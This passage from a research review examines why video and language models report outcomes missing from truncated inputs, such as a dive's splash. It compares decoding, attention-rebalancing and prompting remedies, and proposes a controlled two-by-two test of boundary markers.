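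Unlike probing, knockout changes the network, so it can show what the answer depends on. In *Map the Flow* (2025), blocking attention between frames in the first half of the layers made a video-trained model give wrong and sometimes opposite answers. A version trained only on images was mostly unaffected, presumably because it had never learned to compare frames.

### Replacing the video with blank frames or noise

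Sethuraman and colleagues also tested how much the video affects the first token of Qwen2.5-VL's answer. They kept the prompt the same, replaced the video with black frames or random noise, and measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) ÷ Q(w)), summed over every token w

P(w) is a token's probability with the real video, and Q(w) is its probability with the replacement. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If "yes" has a probability of 90% with the real video and 50% with a blank one, and "no" has the remaining probability in each case, the divergence is about 0.37 using natural logarithms.

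One prompt was an open question about what was happening. The other was a leading multiple-choice question that listed the steps of cooking eggs in their usual order and asked for the last action in the video.

| Measure | Open question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, real video and black frames | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| Divergence, real video and noise | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Share of the first token's attention that goes to the video | 24.6% | 11.8% |

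The researchers describe the video as "causally inert" under the leading question. The video mattered much less there than under the open question, but the two questions also differ in form. A multiple-choice answer usually starts with one of a few letters, so its probabilities have less room to differ than those of an open answer, which can start with many different words. The list of options also adds text that competes with the video for attention. A fairer comparison would use the same multiple-choice format with the steps in a scrambled order.

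The video's influence may not fall steadily as the suggestion in the prompt gets stronger. In a test with four prompts, the divergence between the real and blank videos was 4.27 with no suggestion, 2.06 with a weak one, 2.24 with a strong one and 0.48 with an assertive one. These figures appear to come from a single real video.

A false claim in the prompt also reduced attention to the video. Averaged across layers, attention fell by about 2 percentage points in a base model and 5 points in two models further trained to follow instructions. In those two models, the drop reached about 15 points by the last layer. But the prompts with a claim were longer than the neutral ones, so part of the drop could again come from the extra text.

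Sethuraman and colleagues call their evidence from attention and output probabilities correlational, and the probe results are correlational too. Replacing the video tests whether the input matters, but it can't show at which layer the video loses its influence. All the internal measurements come from one family of models, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

None of these studies used truncated clips. If a clip of a dive is cut before the splash, no layer can encode the splash, so the signal to look for is that the diver is still in the air when the clip ends. A tester could train probes at each layer to tell full dives from cut ones. If the probes succeeded even on cut clips where the model reported a splash, the model encoded the information but did not use it.

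Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on still images in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They looked at cases where LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes", correctly or not, when asked whether an object was in the image. From layer 8 onwards, a probe could detect whether the object was really there.

### Subtracting a degraded copy

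If a prior outweighs the frames, it might help to estimate the prior and subtract it. Contrastive decoding attempts this with a degraded copy of the input, which in Kong and colleagues' version was the video played backwards. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *EventHallusion*, use a copy with fewer frames, and call the method temporal contrastive decoding:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score(all sampled frames) − α × score(fewer frames)

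*CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of such methods for images, gives the same general formula for four of them, which differ in how they degrade the input. In Zhang and colleagues' version, LLaVA-NeXT-Video gets 32 frames for the first score and 8 for the second. The 8 frames still show the objects and the setting but less of the movement, so with them the model should favour words it associates with the scene regardless of what happens in it. The method then removes any token whose adjusted score is below a set fraction of the highest original score.

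They tested the method on their own benchmark of 400 videos and 711 questions. Some of the videos show rare events, such as a woman on a paddle board falling into the water. Others show common events, but the question names a different one. On the yes/no questions, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 67.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, from 32.8% to 34.7% for VideoChat2 and from 63.3% to 66.5% for VILA.

These gains are small, between 8 and 13 more correct answers out of 409. VILA also got slightly worse on videos that show a rare event throughout, falling from 53.5% to 50.9%. The choice of copy also matters. With a single-frame copy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 64.3%, just below its accuracy without the method.

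Research on images gives more reason for doubt. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the improvements from similar methods on a standard object test "highly misleading". Bendre and colleagues found that most of the gain in image captioning came from the cut-off, which made the model choose the most likely token more often. This effect can't explain the gains on *EventHallusion*, because Zhang and colleagues chose the most likely token in both conditions.

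Another result from Bendre and colleagues could apply to video, though. With one of the methods they tested, the subtraction multiplied the odds of a wrong "yes" by about five on average, and it raised the odds of a correct "yes" even more.

### Whether contrast helps with a missing ending

The same thing could happen with a truncated dive. Suppose the model is about to write either "enters the water" or "is in the air", and α is 1, so the formula doubles the real score and subtracts the degraded one. These invented scores give two possible outcomes:

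| Source of the error | Words | Real frames | Degraded copy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frames | enters the water | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| The frames | is in the air | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| The caption so far | enters the water | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The caption so far | is in the air | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the model scores both phrases equally when given the degraded copy. The real frames show a diver falling towards a pool, so the model predicts a splash. The formula treats this prediction as visual evidence, which increases the wrong phrase's lead from 0.5 to 1.0.

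In the second case, the expectation comes from the words already written. After "and finally", for instance, the model may favour "enters the water" even when the degraded copy is entirely black. Subtracting the copy's scores removes much of that preference, and "is in the air" then scores 1.0 higher than "enters the water".

The general rule follows from the formula:

new lead = (1 + α) × lead with real frames − α × lead with degraded copy

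Contrast therefore reduces the wrong phrase's lead only if that lead is larger with the degraded copy than with the real frames. If the two leads are equal, contrast leaves the lead unchanged. At α = 0.5, which worked better than 1.0 in *EventHallusion*, the wrong phrase's lead grows to 0.75 in the first case, and the right phrase still leads by 0.25 in the second.

The evidence from dives points more towards the first case. When Chen and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL more of a dive, it more often said that the missing water entry had happened, so real frames can evidently trigger the script. A copy of the clip with fewer frames would still show the diver in the air and might well produce much the same expectation. If the copy produced a weaker expectation, temporal contrastive decoding would make the error worse.

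A black copy would better isolate the caption's influence, but it would not reduce an expectation that comes from the frames. Noise is less reliable. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports that noisy images sometimes fail to bring out the hallucination, and the subtraction can then make the correct answer less likely. A tester could measure both leads on real truncated clips before choosing a copy, but no one appears to have done this.

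### Reducing the dominance of one frame

Subtraction doesn't change how the model uses the frames. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, try to change how the model divides its attention among them. They found that models often give one frame, which they call the anchor frame, far more attention than the rest. In their eight-frame examples, the anchor frame is frame 1 for Video-LLaVA and frame 7 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

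The anchor frame's content seems to matter little. When the researchers replaced the frame with a black one, both models still gave that position the most attention. Blocking the language model's attention to the anchor frame raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy on *VideoHallucer*, another hallucination benchmark, from 27.1% to 29.3%. Blocking a random frame lowered it to 26.6%, and blocking frame 4 to 25.3%.

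Their remedy keeps every frame but boosts the neglected ones more. In the middle and late layers, it adjusts the attention scores before the model converts them into shares:

gap(i) = (highest frame score − score of frame i) ÷ largest such difference

boost(i) = α + β × gap(i)

new attention score = old score + boost(i) × |old score|

These α and β are separate from those in contrastive decoding. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the dominant frame gets a boost of 0.5 and the most neglected frame gets 0.9. Text tokens get no boost, so the method also increases total attention to the video.

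Liu and colleagues compared it with temporal contrastive decoding and with visual contrastive decoding, which uses a visually distorted copy. These are the overall accuracies on the yes/no questions in *EventHallusion*, with eight frames as the standard input:

| Model | Unchanged | Temporal contrast | Visual contrast | Frame rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 57.2% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 61.4% |
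| Video-LLaVA-7B | 45.7% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.2% | 68.2% | 66.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.1% | 72.9% | 70.7% | 75.8% |

Frame rebalancing did best for all four models. It also added little time, averaging 0.65 seconds per answer, compared with 0.61 for the unchanged model and 1.19 for temporal contrast, which runs the model on two versions of the video. On *VideoHallucer*, however, LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored higher with visual contrast (34.5%) than with rebalancing (32.4%).

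Some of the improvement may come from models answering "no" more often. Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 77.5% on questions that name an event the video doesn't show, where the right answer is "no". It fell from 58.0% to 46.6% on videos that mix common and rare events, where some questions ask whether anything unexpected happened and the right answer is "yes". LLaVA-NeXT-Video shows a weaker version of this pattern. Both Qwen models improved on the mixed videos, so they don't fit the pattern.

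The dominance of one frame may also be only part of the problem. Unmodified Video-LLaVA scored 21.3% on two sections of *VideoHallucer*. It scored 28.6% when only the neglected frames got extra attention, 37.6% when every frame got the same boost, and 43.2% with both changes. Giving the whole video more attention apparently helped more than correcting the balance between frames.

Rebalancing could help or hurt when the video is a truncated dive. In Qwen2.5-VL, the dominant position tends to be near the start or end of the video. The last frames of a cut dive are the best evidence that the diver hasn't reached the water, so a model that neglects them could benefit from paying more attention to them. But if those frames already dominate, the method shifts attention towards the take-off and the flips, which could make the model more likely to describe a splash. Liu and colleagues did not test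 clips cut before an outcome.

The same uncertainty applies to a newer method in *SPOD* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The method measures how the model's internal activations change from one frame to the next, then strengthens the part of the final activations that matches those changes and weakens a part associated with the text and the static scene. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's average score across the three parts of *EventHallusion* from 69.8% to 77.8%, while temporal contrastive decoding left the score at 69.8%. This average gives each part equal weight, so it isn't comparable with the accuracies in the table.

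Lin and colleagues argue that models encode evidence about time but suppress it when they answer. Their internal measurements show that frames at scene changes stand out in the middle layers, but this doesn't show whether the model uses them. The gain from strengthening these signals is better evidence for their argument. However, if a video of a dive ends while the diver is in mid-air, the main change from frame to frame is the fall towards the water, and strengthening that signal might make the splash seem even more likely.

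## Telling the model where the evidence ends

Retraining a model to stop sooner, or subtracting a degraded copy's scores during generation, requires access to the model. Someone who only sends it clips or files can still change the input, the instructions or the form of the answer. They may also know facts missing from the input, for example that a seven-second clip came from a twelve-second recording.

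| Change | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary marker | "The clip stops here. The recording continues." | Where the evidence ends, and that more existed |
| Timestamp or page number | "0:07" or "page 12" | Where the evidence ends |
| The same with a total | "0:07 of 0:12" or "page 12 of 20" | Where the evidence ends, and how much is missing |
| Instruction | "Report only what is visible." | What kind of statement the user wants |
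| Answer format | Separate lists of observed and inferred events, with a time or passage for each | A place for inferences, and something to check |

The instruction and the answer format add no information about the input, so the model still has to determine from the frames whether the splash is there. A marker shows where the input ends, but it doesn't specify whether the user wants a description of the footage or of the whole dive, which was the ambiguity in the sports test.

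A total can also show that nothing is missing. If a backup log is labelled "200 of 340 lines", the success message may be in the other 140. If it is labelled "200 of 200 lines" and has no success message, the backup probably crashed. A line number without a total fits both cases. But the software that sends the file needs access to the total, and a live stream has no total until it ends.

A marker such as "The recording continues" could also backfire, because it confirms that something came after the flips, and a model might treat that as support for the splash.

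### Instructions to report only what is visible

Sethuraman and colleagues gave models very strict instructions in a test where each video had a step missing from the middle. Their prompt asked for exactly one sentence and included the rule "Do NOT infer, complete, or guess any missing steps." Another rule told the model to describe only the visible motion if the video appeared incomplete. Nothing in the prompt indicated whether a video was incomplete.

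This prompt includes a request for one sentence, so it applies to the summary scores, not the multiple-choice ones. That means Gemini 2.5 Pro added something extra in 62% of its summaries even though it was told not to guess.

The instruction may still have helped. The full results give one summary score per model and no score without the instruction, so we can't tell how much worse the summaries would otherwise have been.

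In other tests, similar instructions made GPT-5 Pro decline to answer far more often on simulated physics videos, but they didn't stop models from summarising absent subtopics or agents from misreporting partial data. An instruction to stay within the evidence probably helps most when the model can already tell that something is missing.

### Three prompts for unfinished actions

Ma and Miyao compared several prompts on the same items, so their results do show what a change of wording can do. They tried three additions to their strict basic prompt:

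- The definition prompt explained that "was building" doesn't imply completion, while "was running" does imply that the running took place.
- The step-by-step prompt asked whether the action had an endpoint and whether it was completed, and only then for a label.
- The counterfactual prompt asked for three realistic scenarios in which the action happens but the result isn't achieved, and then for a label.

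Each cell below gives two accuracies in percent. The first is for unfinished actions such as building a gazebo, where the right answer is "Unknown". The second is for valid inferences, such as from "were running" to "ran", where the right answer is "True".

| Model | Basic | Definition | Step by step | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 / 98 | 36 / 99 | 67 / 65 | 97 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 / 100 | 6 / 100 | 41 / 66 | 87 / 19 |
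| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 / 97 | 89 / 72 | 97 / 37 | 100 / 2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 85 / 44 | 100 / 10 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 40 / 94 | 0 / 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 / 100 | 60 / 88 | 98 / 15 | 100 / 0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3 / 100 | 33 / 98 | 38 / 97 | 73 / 24 |
| Average | 9 / 99 | 35 / 94 | 67 / 60 | 80 / 22 |

The counterfactual prompt mostly led models to answer "Unknown" where they had previously answered "True". It raised Llama's accuracy on unfinished actions from 2% to 97%, but lowered its accuracy on valid inferences from 98% to 0%. Answering "Unknown" to every item would score 100% on unfinished actions and 0% on valid inferences, or 50% overall. Averaged over both kinds of item and all seven models, the counterfactual prompt scored 51%, compared with 54% for the basic prompt, 63% for the step-by-step prompt and 64% for the definition prompt.

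The prompt is partly responsible. For the athletes, it requires three scenarios in which they were running but didn't run, and no such scenarios exist. A model that makes some up will conclude that the inference is unsafe. The step-by-step prompt has a milder version of the same flaw, because "Was it completed?" makes sense for a gazebo but not for a run. Ma and Miyao quote one model's reasoning that the running was "not explicitly completed". These two prompts also required a structured answer with reasons, whereas the basic one required a single word, so some of the change could come from the format.

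The definition prompt did the least damage, presumably because it explains when to be cautious. But it had no effect on DeepSeek and hardly any on Mistral, so including the rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model applies it.

The prompts also changed answers about interrupted actions, such as the gazebo whose frame a storm destroyed. On average, models wrongly inferred completion in 54% of these items with the basic prompt, 40% with the definition prompt, 26% with the step-by-step prompt and 17% with the counterfactual prompt. But the share of correct "False" answers was 23%, 34%, 24% and 18% respectively, so with the last two prompts the models mostly switched to "Unknown" even though the text described a failure.

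Size helped more than any of these prompts, since Qwen2.5-32B got over 90% of both kinds of item right with the basic prompt alone.

### Separating what the model saw from what it inferred

For a dive that stops in mid-air, an answer in the last row's format might look like this:

| Event | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The diver jumps from the platform | Observed | 0:02 |
| The diver flips | Observed | 0:03 to 0:06 |
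| The diver enters the water | Inferred | Falling towards the pool at 0:07 |

The model can mention the splash here without reporting it as seen. The times also let a program catch some errors without looking at the video, such as a splash listed as observed at 0:08 in a clip that ends at 0:07. If the model gives 0:06, someone has to check the frames, because a model can invent the time as well as the event.

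Zhang and colleagues tested part of this format in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, using a three-way prompt that let models answer directly, give a guess clearly marked as uncertain, or reply "Cannot be determined from the video." They tested single questions instead of captions and didn't ask for times. The table shows how responses changed from the plain prompt to the three-way prompt, in percent.

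| Model | No evidence: declined | Clues only: declined | Clues only: correct guess, worded as a guess | Answer visible: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.9 → 78.0 | 4.0 → 19.6 | 3.3 → 49.8 | 97.7 → 92.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.4 → 86.2 | 4.3 → 34.8 | 2.1 → 24.3 | 96.7 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.4 → 77.8 | 1.9 → 23.8 | 1.6 → 21.3 | 94.4 → 90.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.6 → 86.8 | 0.2 → 51.3 | 0.0 → 1.6 | 88.6 → 89.3 |
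| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.0 → 32.6 | 0.7 → 3.3 | 0.0 → 0.9 | 87.9 → 85.3 |

When told where the evidence ended, all five models declined more often on questions the video gave no evidence for, and they lost little accuracy on questions whose answers were visible. But they also declined more often when clues supported a guess. Qwen3-VL-8B went from stating nearly all of its guesses as fact to declining half of these questions, and it almost never offered an answer as a guess. Across all ten models in the study, those that declined more unanswerable questions also tended to decline more guessable ones (a correlation of 0.83).

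Most of the open models had particular trouble with questions about events before or after the clip. With the three-way prompt, InternVL3.5 declined 56.0% of unanswerable questions about things too small or blurred to identify, but only 13.6% of those about events outside the clip. Seven of the eight open models declined questions about events outside the clip less often than any other kind of unanswerable question. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a blurred label is visible as a blur, whereas nothing in the frames shows where the clip ends. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better, declining 85.3% and 91.8% of the questions about events outside the clip.

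Models can learn to make hedged guesses instead of refusing or sounding certain. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 questions, including 147 whose target answers had the form "Probably X, because C", where C is a visible clue. Its rate of correct, hedged guesses rose from 1.6% to 40.4%, and it declined only 2.1% of the questions whose answer was visible in the video. In another run, they used refusals as the targets for those 147 questions, and the resulting model declined 91.6% of the guessable questions and 15.7% of the ones whose answer was visible.

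### Has anyone tested the marker by itself?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to isolate the effect of marking where the evidence ends. Such a study would give a model the same truncated video or text with and without the marker and count the endings it adds.

The closest experiment in text is the placeholder test by Fu and colleagues, who marked each gap in a document with either ten underscores or the words "missing line". These are average F1 scores in percent for finding the missing lines:

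| Model | No placeholder | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The underscores alone produced roughly two thirds or more of the improvement, which suggests that marking where a gap is matters more than describing it. But the prompt had already warned that lines might be missing, so the meaning of the underscores was easy to guess. The models also had the complete document for comparison, which a model summarising half a trial report doesn't have.

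Agents gave fewer wrong answers when a tool returned a message that the data was unavailable than when it returned part of the data without warning. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking where the data ends, because the message replaced the partial data instead of accompanying it.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues shows why a test of boundary markers needs a control. They took 100 questions that the video couldn't answer and added a false claim that it clearly showed the answer. Models that accepted the claim should have declined to answer less often. With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra instead declined 56.0% of the time, up from 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 40.8% of the time, up from 27.0%. The three open models also declined slightly more often. Perhaps any remark about the evidence, true or false, makes a model more careful. A boundary marker could have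 the same effect without the model using the information in it.

### Counting what the model leaves out

The easiest way to avoid a false ending is to write nothing. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, therefore give video captions two scores. For the first, a language model checks each sentence of the caption against a detailed human description:

hallucination cost = (unsupported sentences + penalties for actions in the wrong order) ÷ highest possible total

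The omission cost swaps the two texts and measures how much of the human description is missing from the caption. Both are percentages, and lower is better.

A version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video trained with direct preference optimisation had a hallucination cost of 45%, close to GPT-4o's 44% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 41%. Its omission cost was 85%, compared with about 60% for Gemini. The LLaVA model kept its hallucination cost near those of the leading models of the time partly by leaving things out. The hallucination cost is probably too high for every model, since it also counts true details that the human description doesn't mention.

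Most of the 23 models that Rawal and colleagues tested omitted more than they invented. Models with a low hallucination cost also tended to have a low omission cost (a correlation of 0.65), so a model can become more accurate without leaving more out.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) warn about cut inputs in *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?*. They tested models on optical spectra, which record how a material responds to light at each wavelength. One question was which part of a given range contained the lowest point. Some spectra lacked the data around that point, so the right answer was "cannot be determined". Others lacked only data outside the range, so the question could still be answered.

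A small model fine-tuned without harmless cuts learned to abstain whenever any data was missing. When Wang and colleagues added harmless cuts to its training, the model in all six training runs abstained 90 to 100 percentage points more often after a harmful cut than after a harmless one. With the same amount of extra data but no harmless cuts, the model still abstained whenever any data was missing in five of the six runs. On a second set of spectra, from gold particles, the two kinds of training worked about equally well.

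A boundary marker could become the same kind of shortcut. If the marker appears only on clips that lack the splash, a model can get a perfect score by leaving out the ending whenever the marker is present.

### A two-by-two test

A better test would also put the marker on clips that show the ending. Suppose a tester has 100 recordings of dives that each continue for several seconds after the splash. The tester cuts two clips from each recording, one that stops before the diver enters the water and one that stops two seconds after. Both clips stop before the recording does, so the marker "The clip stops here. The recording continues." is true of both, and a model can't use it to tell whether the splash is missing.

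The model describes every clip once with the marker and once without it. The test can use the neutral captioning prompt from Chen and colleagues. Their yes/no questions about full and cut clips already resemble the unmarked half of this test.

The unsupported ending rate, used above for trial reports, works here for the clips that stop before the splash. The opposite mistake needs a rate of its own:

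withheld ending rate = captions that don't report the splash as fact ÷ clips that show it

A caption that ends "and probably enters the water" is acceptable if the clip stops in mid-air, but if the clip shows the splash, the caption counts as a withheld ending because the model has described a visible event as a guess.

These invented counts are for two models that behave identically without the marker:

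| Condition | Splash missing: captions that report it | Splash shown: captions that withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, no marker | 50 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Model A, marker | 15 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Model B, marker | 15 of 100 | 39 of 100 |

On the cut clips alone, the marker looks equally good for both models, since unsupported endings fall from 50% to 15%. To find out whether a model has become better at telling the clips apart, the tester can subtract:

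separation = share that report the splash when it is shown − share that report it when it is missing

Without the marker, the separation between the two groups is 96 − 50 = 46 points. With it, model A's separation rises to 92 − 15 = 77 points, while model B's stays at 61 − 15 = 46. Model B's rate of reported splashes falls by 35 points in both groups, so the marker only makes it report fewer splashes and doesn't help it tell the groups apart. Someone using model B to search an archive for completed dives would miss 39 of every 100.

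A change as small as a rise from 4 to 8 withheld endings in 100 clips could easily be chance, so a tester would need several hundred recordings to show that the marker does little harm.

The tester should also run each clip with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as a note on the frame rate. If that sentence reduces unsupported endings as much as the marker does, the model isn't using the marker's content. Two more versions, "0:07" and "0:07 of 0:12", would separate the effect of stating where the clip ends from the effect of stating that the full video is longer. Adding the instruction or the answer format to all four conditions would show whether either works better with a marker.

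The same design works for text. One copy of a trial report could stop just before the verdict, and another just after it but before the sentencing. The first could be accurately labeled "page 12 of 20" and the second "page 13 of 20", but only the second would contain a verdict to report.
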